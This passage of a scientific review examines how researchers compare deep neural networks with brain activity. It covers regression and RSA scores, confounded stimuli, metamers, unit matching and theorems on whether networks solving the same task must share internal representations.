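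The formula matched the measured errors of 516 layers from 32 networks with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2. Effective dimensionality alone did not correlate well with the error. To see what training contributes, Canatar and colleagues combined the λs of a trained ResNet50 with the Ws of an untrained one, and the reverse. Most of the improvement in predicting IT came from the Ws. Training had brought the network's components closer to the patterns in the IT responses, which a change in dimensionality alone can't do.

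The two studies used mostly the same IT recordings but different networks. Elmoznino and Bonner used similar architectures because design choices such as normalisation change D for reasons unrelated to learning. They give the same explanation for why Conwell and colleagues found no link between dimensionality and brain prediction across very different trained networks. Dimensionality is therefore a plausible explanation of why one ResNet layer predicts IT better than another, but a weaker explanation of why trained networks predict it better than untrained ones.

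The formula also shows how two networks can have the same score for different reasons. A total error of 0.4 could come from a single component that the regression misses completely, or from four that contribute 0.1 each. A ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial images predicted IT about as well as a standard one, but fewer components accounted for most of its error.

### Stimuli whose features go together

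Even a low-dimensional network can predict a neuron's responses while computing a different feature, if the two features vary together across the experimenter's images. Suppose a neuron responds only to how round an object is, and a unit in the network responds only to how glossy it is. The table gives their responses on a scale from 0 to 10, and an experimenter could show either of two sets of four objects.

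| Object | Neuron (roundness) | Unit (gloss) | In set 1 | In set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 9 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Dog | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Light bulb | 8 | 9 | yes | no |
| Teddy bear | 3 | 1 | yes | no |
| Tennis ball | 8 | 1 | no | yes |
| Kitchen knife | 1 | 9 | no | yes |

In set 1, the round objects are also the glossy ones. The unit's responses correlate with the neuron's at 0.97, and the RSA score is 0.94, using the difference between two responses as the distance. Testing the fit on more balloons and teddy bears wouldn't expose the mistake, because roundness and gloss go together in those images too. In set 2, the correlation drops to −0.08. The RSA score drops to −0.47, because the objects most alike in roundness now differ in gloss.

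This example adapts one from *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) then tested the idea on full-sized networks. They trained one network normally on small photographs in ten categories, and others on the same photographs with one altered pixel whose position revealed the category. The networks trained on the altered photographs learned to use only that pixel. They classified perfectly when it was present but performed close to chance without it.

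For one of these networks, the team chose pixel positions so that categories the normal network treated as similar had pixels close together. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between this network and the normal one was nearly as high as between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to the normal network's similarities.

A repeat of the experiment used IT recordings from macaques and added a small patch to each image. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched IT responses as closely as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the original images did. The monkeys had never seen the patches, so their IT responses could not have depended on them.

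The match depended on patches that the researchers had placed according to the IT data, and no natural image set contains such patches. Dujmović and colleagues reply that natural categories create a milder version of the same problem. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships and planes in all three, so systems that use different features could still group the images in similar ways. Their experiments prove that two systems can have a high RSA score while using completely different strategies, but don't show how often this happens with the networks and images that modellers normally use.

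### Simple features take up most of the activity

The measures also give most weight to whatever varies most in a population's activity, which may not be what matters most for behaviour. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two facts about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The trained networks reported both perfectly on new strings.

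The easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance in the last internal layer. When the researchers kept only the two strongest principal components, a network still classified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which required at least four components. The weak signal still affected the network's output, since pushing the layer's activity along the hard feature's direction flipped the answer about that feature and left the other answer unchanged.

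Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. The gap disappeared when the team also counted all the activity related to the four digits, since a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways. Some combinations of training algorithm and regularisation reversed the bias, and ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour in images of single objects, even though they learned colour first.

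This can seriously distort RSA results. Two networks that both computed hard features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes another way that codes serving the same function can have different similarity tables.

The bias could also make scores overstate how closely a network matches the brain. Lampinen and colleagues speculate that if brains also represent simple features most strongly, a network could explain most of the variance in a brain area yet miss its most complex computations. Brains learn differently from networks and have to save energy, so their biases may differ. But if brains do share this bias, the variance a network leaves unexplained could matter more than its size suggests.

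### The case against prediction as a test

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a general argument from problems of this kind. The journal published the paper with replies from other researchers.

1. Researchers call deep networks the best models of human vision because the networks predict well: they predict the objects in photographs, the errors people make, and brain responses.
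2. The images in these tests vary in many ways at once. Good predictions on them therefore test no hypothesis about which features the network or the brain uses.
3. A network that uses very different features could predict just as well.
4. Psychological experiments do test such hypotheses, by changing one feature and holding others fixed. Networks fail to reproduce most of the results.
5. Good predictions therefore don't justify calling the networks good models of human vision, and modellers should concentrate on explaining experiments.

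The second premise is somewhat too strong for the IT recordings behind Brain-Score. The images used in those recordings had random backgrounds, so a network couldn't use the background to identify the object, but they did not separate an object's shape from its texture or material. The patch experiments suggest that the third premise could be true.

The fourth premise matters most, because without it the argument shows only that the evidence is weak. For example, networks trained on ImageNet often rely more on texture than shape, while people mostly rely on shape. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024) call for RSA studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways. They treat the conflict between high RSA scores and failures on psychological experiments as something to explain.

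In one commentary, Tal Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. On this view, when some networks fail to reproduce an experiment, that counts only against those networks, and a different architecture or training goal might succeed. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to reject the whole approach, but by the same reasoning, a high score supports only the particular network that achieved it.

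Katherine Hermann and colleagues argued that networks should learn more human-like tasks before being expected to produce human-like results. The ResNets' preference for shape when they had to report several properties of an object fits this reply, because it suggests that reliance on texture isn't built into the architecture. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others objected that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model that can take any image as input. They proposed adding more comparisons with human behaviour to the public benchmarks. That would answer the complaint about missing experiments, provided that a network's failures on them aren't hidden in an average score.

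Yamins and Nayebi later gave a different reason to think the neural match is real. They argue that a layer's high dimensionality alone can't explain why layers match visual areas in order, because the layer with the most dimensions should then predict every area best.

This is a good objection to the simplest version of the dimensionality account. The results of Canatar and colleagues support it for IT, where late layers did better because their components were better aligned with the neurons. In V1, the advantage of early layers came from how variance was spread across components (the λs). Dimensionality could also explain part of the ordering if each area has its own best dimensionality. Elmoznino and Bonner found that dimensionality tends to rise with depth, and that the dimensionality that predicted best seemed to rise from V1 to V2 and from V4 to IT. The ordering is therefore evidence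 of more than a generic advantage for rich layers, but it doesn't show that a layer and its matching area use the same features, let alone the same mechanism.

### The dispute over grid cells

Networks can also match the brain because of a design choice that has little to do with the task. The best-known dispute about this concerns grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. From 2018, several groups reported that recurrent networks developed similar units when they learned path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. This seemed to explain grid cells as a solution to that task.

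In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged the explanation. They trained many networks of different designs and found that most learned to track position without developing grid-like units. Whether the lattices appeared depended on how the researchers had encoded position in the networks' training target. They appeared when the target consisted of simulated "place cells", each active around one location and suppressed in a ring around it. The width of each cell's active area also influenced the spacing of the lattice. Han and colleagues cite the study as evidence that modellers underestimate the effect of such settings.

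Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had published one of the original models, replied that they expected this sensitivity, because their theory already specified which targets and constraints should produce lattices, and the networks without lattices mostly failed to meet those conditions. The two sides agree on much of what the networks do, but disagree about whether the required conditions are reasonable assumptions about the brain or choices that build in the result. Recordings could help settle this, because the assumptions are reasonable only if real place cells have the ring of suppression that the successful networks were trained to reproduce, or if something else in the circuit plays the same role.

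## Which stricter tests tell models and brains apart?

The usual regression from units to neurons can mix units freely, and it leaves out anything in the network that the fit doesn't need. Newer tests examine the omitted units, limit the mixing, or compare something more specific than an average score. Most of them use a second brain as the standard.

Jenelle Feather, Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues set out that standard in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025). Alan Turing's original test concerned only a machine's behaviour. The NeuroAI Turing Test also requires a network's internal activity to be indistinguishable from a brain's, within the normal variation between individuals. To apply the test, researchers measure how closely two animals' recordings match, then check whether the network's activity matches an animal's recordings as closely.

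The test can show that a network is less like a brain than another brain is, but only if the measure it uses can detect the difference. In the comparison by Höfling and colleagues described earlier, the best networks reached this standard with regression but showed no such saturation with RSA.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, reversed the regression by predicting each model unit's activity from a weighted sum of the responses of recorded macaque IT neurons. If a unit responds to something that the neurons don't encode, no set of weights will predict its activity.

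Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in IT often contained units that IT responses could not predict. Prediction between monkeys worked equally well in both directions, so regression doesn't automatically produce an asymmetry. However, researchers can record every unit in a network but only a small sample of IT neurons, so a fuller recording might predict some of these units.

Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and the others "unique". Their paper *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025) reports that the best-predicted units predicted how well people and macaques told objects apart better than the worst-predicted units did. The unique units may partly reflect quirks of individual networks. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 networks and found that those that shared more features with other networks also predicted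 macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74.

Reverse predictivity detects features that a network has and the brain lacks, while the usual regression misses them. But it can't separate features that occur together in the test images, like roundness and gloss in the earlier example, because each predicts the other.

In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tried to reduce the asymmetry through training. They trained a ResNet-50 by contrastive learning, without neural data, and added a penalty to control how the variance of one layer's activity was spread across its principal components. If the variance of component i is proportional to i^(−α), a larger α concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. The penalty pushed α towards a chosen value.

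In the networks with the largest α, IT explained an average of 29% of the variance in the units, up from 12%. The combined score, 2FR/(F + R), where F and R are the forward and reverse scores, rose from about 20% to 31%. These rounded figures imply that the forward score fell from around half of the variance, or more, to about a third, although Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss as modest.

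The penalty also reduced the layer's effective dimensionality. A lower-dimensional layer should be easier to predict from 168 recording sites, whether or not it is more like IT. The higher combined score shows that training can reduce the asymmetry, but it's weak evidence that the network has become a better model of the brain.

### Matching single units

Regression in both directions still allows units to be mixed. A stricter approach matches individual units with individual neurons. One-to-one matching finds the pairing with the highest average correlation, but it requires two populations of the same size.

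Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed that restriction. If one population has M units and the other has N, each unit in the first distributes a total weight of 1/M among possible partners, and each unit in the second receives a total of 1/N. The score is

s = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i and unit j, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight on that match. With equal numbers of units, this gives the same result as one-to-one matching.

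The limits on the weights prevent a large network from matching everything. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, and network Z contains copies of all six. If each unit in X and Y were paired with the most similar unit in Z, both networks would match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each of them a score of 0.5 with Z, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in that network.

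Khosla and Williams used this score to test for privileged axes, which are particular directions in activity space that single units encode and that recur from one network to another. They gradually rotated one network's activity, replacing its units with mixtures of units. This rotation would not change CKA. The soft matching score was highest before the rotation and fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened whether the two networks differed in random starting weights, architecture or training images.

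Individual units are therefore more alike across networks than expected by chance, though far from identical. A likely reason is that the activation function, such as the threshold in a convolutional layer, acts on each unit separately, which makes a unit's own axis different from an arbitrary mixture of units. The rotation tests compared artificial networks, so they don't establish that the brain has privileged axes too.

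Soft matching can also separate models that regression ranks alike. Khosla and Williams compared four object-recognition networks with fMRI from four people who viewed 1,000 photographs. Regression gave similar rankings across the ventral, lateral and dorsal visual streams. With soft matching, convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than transformers did, and all four networks matched the ventral stream better than the lateral or dorsal stream.

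Soft matching is useful for detecting a network that has the right information but combines it wrongly in individual units. The fMRI result is less specific, because a match between a unit and a voxel doesn't show that any single neuron behaves like the unit. A low score is also ambiguous, since two brains may not match neuron for neuron either.

### A mapping strict enough for real animals

One person's neocortex can have up to twice as many neurons as another's, so exact one-to-one matching of neurons would fail even between human brains. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Imran Thobani and colleagues use such differences to decide how strict a comparison between models and brains should be. Their inter-animal transform class is the smallest set of functions that maps responses between animals as accurately as possible. The same functions should map a good model's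 responses to an animal's, and the animal's to the model's.

Nobody knows the exact set, so the team compared several candidates. A good candidate should predict an area's responses from the same area in another animal, and it should also keep different areas apart. The team measured this specificity with the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals, and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.5. A stricter method can make areas harder to identify if it raises both values. For example, if a rises to 0.8 and b to 0.9, the score falls to 0.11.

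The researchers first simulated a population by training copies of a contrastive AlexNet, a model of mouse visual cortex, from different random starts. The units used the softplus activation function, f(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of a threshold. Linear regression predicted the middle layers of one copy from those of another only moderately well.

The units' inputs told a different story. Before the activation function, the copies were close to linearly related at every layer. The activation function disrupted this relationship, and the next layer's weighted sums restored it. The team calls this repeated separation and rejoining the "zippering" effect. Two units with exactly opposite inputs show how it can happen:

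| Image | Input to unit A | Input to unit B | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 5 | 0.01 | 5.01 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 5 | −5 | 5.01 | 0.01 |

A straight line predicts B's input perfectly from A's input, but it explains only 59% of the variance in B's output when given A's output. The zippering transform avoids this problem in three steps:

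1. Undo the activation function to recover the first network's inputs.
2. Fit a linear map from these to the second network's inputs.
3. Apply the activation function again to predict the second network's outputs.

The transform predicted the same layer in another copy much better than linear regression did. A flexible seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did not do substantially better, so the transform's accuracy was probably close to the maximum possible. The transform also had higher specificity than regression, soft matching or RSA. Soft matching had the lowest accuracy, and it sometimes scored neighbouring layers as less alike than layers further apart.

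Thobani and colleagues then compared the methods on recordings from six visual areas in 31 mice that viewed 118 stimuli. The recordings contain each neuron's firing rate, which corresponds to a unit's output, but not its summed input. The exact activation function is also unknown, so the team used an approximate version of the transform. This version again best predicted responses in the same area of another mouse, ahead of linear regression, and soft matching predicted them worst.

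In human fMRI from seven visual areas, ridge regression had the best accuracy and specificity. Zippering came close in accuracy but did not clearly improve on it, perhaps because each voxel pools the responses of many neurons, which blurs the effect of each neuron's activation function. Regressions restricted to a few units also did worse. The best mapping therefore depends partly on how researchers record brain activity.

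Regression is usually run from network units to voxels, but running it from voxels to units as well also revealed differences that the usual direction missed. Some networks were trained with a constraint on how their units were arranged in space, to resemble the spatial arrangement of neurons in cortex. Regression from units to voxels barely separated these networks from ordinary ones, while regression from voxels to units gave them higher scores. The two directions together separated the models more than soft matching did. Ordinary regression run in both directions may therefore provide much of what looked like an advantage of strict matching.

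These comparisons can detect activity that ordinary differences between animals would not explain, and in the simulations they were sensitive to one detail of mechanism, the activation function. But the specificity score measures how well a method separates brain areas or layers, and a method could do this well yet fail to separate two mechanisms that might operate in the same area. The simulated individuals also differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, while real animals differ in many other ways.

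### Stimuli that a network treats as identical

Prediction tests use images or sounds that the experimenter has chosen in advance. Model metamers are stimuli built from the network itself. A metamer is physically different from an original image or sound but produces almost the same activity at a chosen layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

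1. Record the network's activity at one layer in response to a natural image or sound.
2. Start from random noise and record the activity that it produces.
3. Keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the noise, a little at a time, to reduce the difference between the two patterns of activity.
4. Accept the result only if the match is far closer than for two random natural stimuli and the network gives both the same label.

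In a feedforward network, two inputs that produce the same activity at one layer, called metamers, must also match at every later layer. If the network discards only differences that people also ignore when they recognise things, people should be able to recognise its metamers. The metamers need not look or sound exactly like the originals, because people may notice differences that don't affect recognition.

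For vision, people sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early layers often looked much like the originals, but people recognized them less often the later the layer they came from, and were near chance for the last layers. The team found this in all ten standard networks it tested. Four of the first five had ranked between first and eleventh on a neural prediction benchmark.

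In the hearing test, people listened to two-second clips and chose the word in the middle of each from 793 options. Their recognition also fell sharply for late-layer metamers, which sounded like noise. In vision, networks trained without labels had the same problem. So did networks trained to rely less on texture, so texture bias can't explain the result.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to fool it, made metamers more recognisable to people in vision and hearing. Training on random alterations of the same size didn't have this benefit. But among adversarially trained vision networks, those that were harder to fool did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

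A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet supports the same distinction. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution, which prevents false patterns. The other began with filters modelled on V1 and was trained with added noise. The two networks were equally resistant to adversarial examples, but people recognised the first network's metamers more often. None of the changes made late-layer metamers as recognisable as natural stimuli.

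Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that its task doesn't require it to. Feather and colleagues found that some changes made metamers more recognisable without improving the usual neural prediction scores, so the two tests measure different things.

Metamers can reveal whether a network discards information that people need, and at which layer, but not whether it keeps information they don't need. A system that simply copied every pixel would have no misleading metamers but would be a useless model of recognition. The test also uses people's answers, so it doesn't show which brain area responds differently from the network.

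A related approach uses "controversial stimuli", on which competing models make different predictions. These stimuli can separate models that do equally well on ordinary images, but they can't expose an error that all the models share. Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte review the approach in *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute*.

### Which parts of the response does a network predict?

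Two networks can get the same average score by predicting different parts of a brain area's activity. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) separated these parts in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, using fMRI from eight people who repeatedly viewed 515 photographs. The recordings covered V1, V2, V3 and the human counterpart of V4.

Each image produces a pattern of responses across an area's voxels, and each pattern is a point in a space with one axis per voxel. The team predicted half of a person's repeated responses from the other half and looked for directions in this space that appeared consistently in the predictions. They then predicted the same person's responses from another person's brain or from a network, and measured how much of each direction the new predictions covered. Coverage is 1 if the direction lies within the space of predicted patterns and 0 if it is at right angles to that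 space.

Another person's brain covered 96% of the most reproducible direction on average, and 87% of the first ten when more reproducible directions were given more weight. The team then compared trained and untrained copies of the same architecture whose prediction accuracy differed by no more than 0.01. In 21 of 29 pairs, the trained network had higher coverage, and the gap was larger than 90% of the gaps between similarly accurate human brains. So although untrained networks often predict visual cortex well, training can change which parts of the response a network captures even when it adds little to the average score.

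Coverage can reveal a dimension missing from a network's predictions, but it doesn't measure how accurately the network predicts that dimension for each image. A network could produce the right range of patterns but assign some of them to the wrong images, so Nakamura and colleagues report coverage alongside prediction accuracy. They don't identify what each dimension represents, so a gap in coverage doesn't show which visual feature is missing.

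Höfling and colleagues used the relationships between areas as another check. One person's V1 should match another person's V1 better than it matches areas that do very different things. For each of 19 visual regions, the team listed how well one person's activity in that region matched every region in another person. These lists, called alignment patterns, were consistent between people and differed from region to region. For six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, the patterns also resembled the physical connections measured in 1,065 other people more than expected by chance.

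A layer that models V1 should reproduce V1's pattern. If it matches V1 and later areas equally well, it may contain enough varied features to predict all of them. Höfling and colleagues measured the correlation between each network's pattern and the human pattern, mainly using representational similarity analysis (RSA). None of the 47 networks was as similar to human brains as human brains were to each other.

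The test also separated networks with equally good ordinary scores. For most regions, few networks were statistically equivalent to the best one on both the ordinary score and the pattern. The V-JEPA 2 networks had the highest ordinary scores but failed to meet both criteria in most regions.

Alignment patterns are good for detecting a network layer that predicts many areas without resembling any one of them, but they don't show which features produce a correct pattern. For example, a layer might reproduce V1's pattern partly because its units respond to small parts of the image, while computing something different from V1 within each part.

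### Comparing decisions image by image

The last of these tests keeps only the activity that helps distinguish object categories. Yu Qian, Wilson Geisler and Xue-Xin Wei describe it in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the direction in a network's or monkey's activity that best separated them. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which shows how strongly the activity favours one category over the other.

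They then correlated the decision variables of two systems separately within each category. A high score therefore requires the systems to agree on which cars look most like chairs, as well as on which images show cars. The researchers corrected the result for noise by splitting the neurons or units in half.

In V4 and IT recordings from two macaques, the correlation between the monkeys was 0.57. The correlation between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet averaged 0.29. More accurate networks matched the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and similarity to the monkeys. Networks trained on larger datasets averaged 0.24.

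On the decision-variable test, adversarially trained networks scored an average of 0.27 when compared with the monkeys, but 0.69 when compared with one another. The same training had made metamers more recognisable, so the two tests lead to different conclusions about whether it makes a network more like a primate. The conclusions can differ because metamers show what a network discards, while decision variables show how it orders ordinary images of objects.

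Decision variable correlation can detect networks that are equally accurate but reach the right category in different ways. It ignores everything that doesn't help with the chosen categories, including much of what IT represents about an object's position and pose. It also assumes that the brain reads out categories in the best linear way, although these monkeys viewed the images without making decisions about them. The standard of 0.57 comes from a single pair of monkeys, so recordings from more animals could change the size of the gap.

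## Does solving the same task force the same internal solution?

Goal-driven modelling assumes that a hard enough task has few workable solutions. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to replace this intuition with proofs and direct tests. Some results show that two networks must match unit for unit if they meet certain conditions. Others show that a trained network's internal activity can change drastically while its outputs stay almost the same.

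### Harder tasks have fewer solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins named the intuition the contravariance principle in a paper they posted online in 2021 and published in a journal in 2024. Under this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer networks can solve it, and the more alike those networks will be. One task is harder than another, in this sense, if every network that solves the first also solves the second. A network that recognises a thousand kinds of object in photographs can probably also tell a circle from a square on a grey background, but many networks that can tell the shapes apart can't recognise the objects. The principle implies that researchers should train networks and test animals on demanding natural tasks rather than simplified ones.

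By definition, adding a requirement to a task can't add solutions, but it doesn't follow that the remaining solutions are more alike. If half the towns on a map disappeared at random, the rest would be about as widely scattered as before. A brain's structure may also come from something other than the task, such as its ancestry or the way it develops, and then there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on the task to share it.

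### From matching layers to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi proved a version of the claim that networks solving the same task have similar internal solutions. Their networks alternate between weighted sums and a fixed nonlinear function. Let z(x) be the list of a layer's weighted sums for stimulus x, before the nonlinear function is applied. The proofs use two definitions.

Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if

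z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

for every stimulus, where a is a list of constants and T is a matrix that loses no information. This is the kind of match that linear regression looks for, and it allows any mixing of units. The networks are strongly aligned if every unit in A has its own counterpart in B with the same summed input, apart from a scale factor in the case of simple thresholded units.

Weak alignment between A and B at one layer doesn't imply strong alignment, but the first theorem shows that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, at least for the units that the task uses. In a small example that shows why, B's two summed inputs are the sum and the difference of A's, and a threshold then sets negative values to zero.

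| Stimulus | A's summed inputs | A's outputs | B's summed inputs | B's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The two networks are weakly aligned before the threshold, but no linear map can undo the mixing after it. Suppose a unit in A's next layer receives only the output of A's first unit, which is 1 for stimulus 1 and 0 for the others. No weighted sum of B's outputs plus a constant can reproduce this input. Stimulus 2 requires the constant to be 0, and stimuli 3 and 4 then require both weights to be 0, so the sum for stimulus 1 is 0 instead of 1.

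The general proof for thresholded units uses the places where a layer's response bends. Each unit's output bends where its summed input crosses zero, and a linear map that loses no information cannot create or remove a bend. If the next layers are linearly related, the bends in A and B must be in the same places. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so each unit that causes a bend in A has a counterpart in B.

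A unit counts as used if the stimuli push its summed input to both sides of zero and the next layer gives its output some weight. The theorem guarantees that

share of A's units with a counterpart in B ≥ m/d

where d is the number of units in A's layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that architecture could do the task to the required accuracy. Yamins and Nayebi treat m as a measure of the task's difficulty. In a layer of 1,000 units, a task that needs at least 600 guarantees that 60% of the units match. A task that needs only 50 guarantees 5%.

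Real networks are never exactly aligned. In the approximate version of the theorem, the guaranteed share of matching units falls as the mismatch at the two layers grows, at a rate that depends on a constant. The proof shows that this constant exists but doesn't give its value, so researchers can't yet use a regression score to calculate how many units are guaranteed to match.

### From the last layer back to the first

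The first theorem assumes weak alignment at two layers but gives no reason why two networks should be weakly aligned. The second main result requires weak alignment only at the last layer compared. Two networks with identical outputs meet this condition when that layer is the output layer.

The proof works backwards from the last layer. Activity there is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so A and B provide two such sums for the same quantity. If every unit contributes to its sum in a distinctive way, the two sums can be equal only if the units match. The previous layer is then strongly aligned too, and the same argument applies to the layer before it. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, after the pattern that Thobani and colleagues observed between copies of AlexNet.

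If the last layers differ slightly, the error can grow at each step back:

share of matching units ≥ 1 − e²(L₁L₂⋯)² / [(1 − θ)² d]

Here e is the mismatch at the last layer, θ is how close two units must be to count as a match (1 is perfect), and each L is an upper limit on how much one step can magnify the error. For a layer of 1,000 units five steps before the last, with e = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, the formula guarantees that at least 94% of the units match if every L is 1.5. If every L is 2, the result is below zero, so the formula guarantees nothing. Nobody has yet calculated these limits for the networks that modellers use.

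The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Minimality.** Each unit must contribute something that no other unit in its layer does. The layer can't contain copies, exact opposites or unused units.
- **Genericity.** There are exceptions to the theorem, but they fill none of the space of possible weights, just as a line fills none of the area of a page. Weights chosen at random would almost certainly avoid them. Training doesn't choose weights at random, though Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should favour the exceptions.
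- **Agreement at the end.** The activity at the last layer must be linearly related across a continuous range of stimuli, not just a few test images.
- **Suitable units.** The main proofs cover thresholded and softplus units. An extension covers transformers, and Yamins and Nayebi expect similar results for other designs.

The condition that two systems agree at their final stages is hard to meet in a comparison between a network and a brain. A network that names ImageNet categories and a monkey's visual system have no output in common, and nobody has shown that their final stages are linearly related.

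Minimality is the most doubtful assumption, because modern networks have far more weights than they need. Yamins and Nayebi reply that layer width matters, not the total number of weights. A ResNet's layers are modest in width for a task as broad as ImageNet, and language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. They also speculate that saving energy makes real brains close to minimal. These arguments are indirect, and narrowing or pruning layers could more directly measure how many units a task needs.

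### The same output from a different representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, examined what happens without minimality. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function, which are simple enough to describe completely. The hidden activity is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Inserting any invertible matrix Q and its inverse gives

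W₂Q⁻¹ · QW₁x = W₂W₁x

The hidden activity changes from W₁x to QW₁x, but the output stays the same.

For example, suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has to copy its input. In the simplest solution, both layers of weights pass each number on unchanged. Now let Q add twice the second number to the first, and let Q⁻¹ subtract it again.

| Stimulus | Input and output | Hidden activity before | Hidden activity after |
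|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| C | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| D | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −1 |

At first, A's squared distance from both B and D is 2. Afterwards, its squared distance is still 2 from B but 10 from D. The two versions of the network compute exactly the same function, but the RSA score between them is 0.45 and the CKA is 0.73. Unrestricted linear regression would find a perfect match.

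Braun and colleagues showed an extreme case of this freedom. Their network learned where each item in a set belonged in a hierarchy, and they chose weights that arranged the hidden activity for the items in the shape of an elephant. The network still solved the task perfectly. Conversely, two networks with the same hidden activity can compute different functions if their output weights differ.

### When the similarity matrix is unique

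Some kinds of solution allow only one table of similarities between stimuli, such as those that minimise the sum of all the squared weights. In the copying example, inserting Q raises this sum from 4 to 12. Apart from rotation, Q stretches or shrinks activity along perpendicular directions. Stretching by a factor s adds s² to the sum in the first layer and 1/s² in the second, and s² + 1/s² is smallest when s is 1. So the solutions with the smallest sum can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves every distance between stimuli unchanged.

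The other kind minimises the squared hidden activity plus the squared output weights. Its similarity matrix is also unique but generally differs from the first kind's. The minimum-activity solution reflects the structure of the required outputs, while the minimum-weight solution also reflects input statistics. Two networks could therefore compute the same function, each with the unique geometry for its kind, and still have an RSA score below 1.

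Braun and colleagues then asked what might lead a brain or a network to such a solution. Doing well on new data doesn't, and nor does resistance to noise in the input. With input noise of variance σ², the average error is

(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖² + constant

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The error depends only on the product of the two layers, in which Q cancels out. If the noise is in the weights instead, the average error for P stimuli, with suitably scaled noise, is

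(1/2P) (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant)

where X holds all the stimuli. Now each layer matters separately. Strong hidden activity magnifies noise in the output weights, and large output weights magnify noise in the first layer. In the copying example, inserting Q leaves the effect of input noise unchanged but triples the part of the weight-noise error that depends on the solution. Resistance to weight noise therefore selects the minimum-activity solutions, whose similarity matrix is unique.

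Connections between neurons fluctuate, so brains would benefit from solutions that tolerate noisy weights. Networks trained from small starting weights also tend towards small-weight solutions. This could explain why a network and a brain area have similar geometry even though the task permits many others. Braun and colleagues rescaled, copied or added units in thresholded networks with 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits. These changes preserved the networks' function but made them lose accuracy faster under weight noise. However, the study didn't test whether brain areas are near a minimum-activity solution.

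Even with linear regression, how well one network predicts another depends on more than whether they compute the same function. Braun and colleagues compared pairs of linear networks as their weights drifted among equivalent solutions. Pairs with the same function predicted each other only slightly better on average than pairs with different functions. The kind of solution mattered more. A hidden layer that also carried irrelevant information about the input could predict a minimal layer well, but not the other way round.

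### Extra units can dominate the comparison

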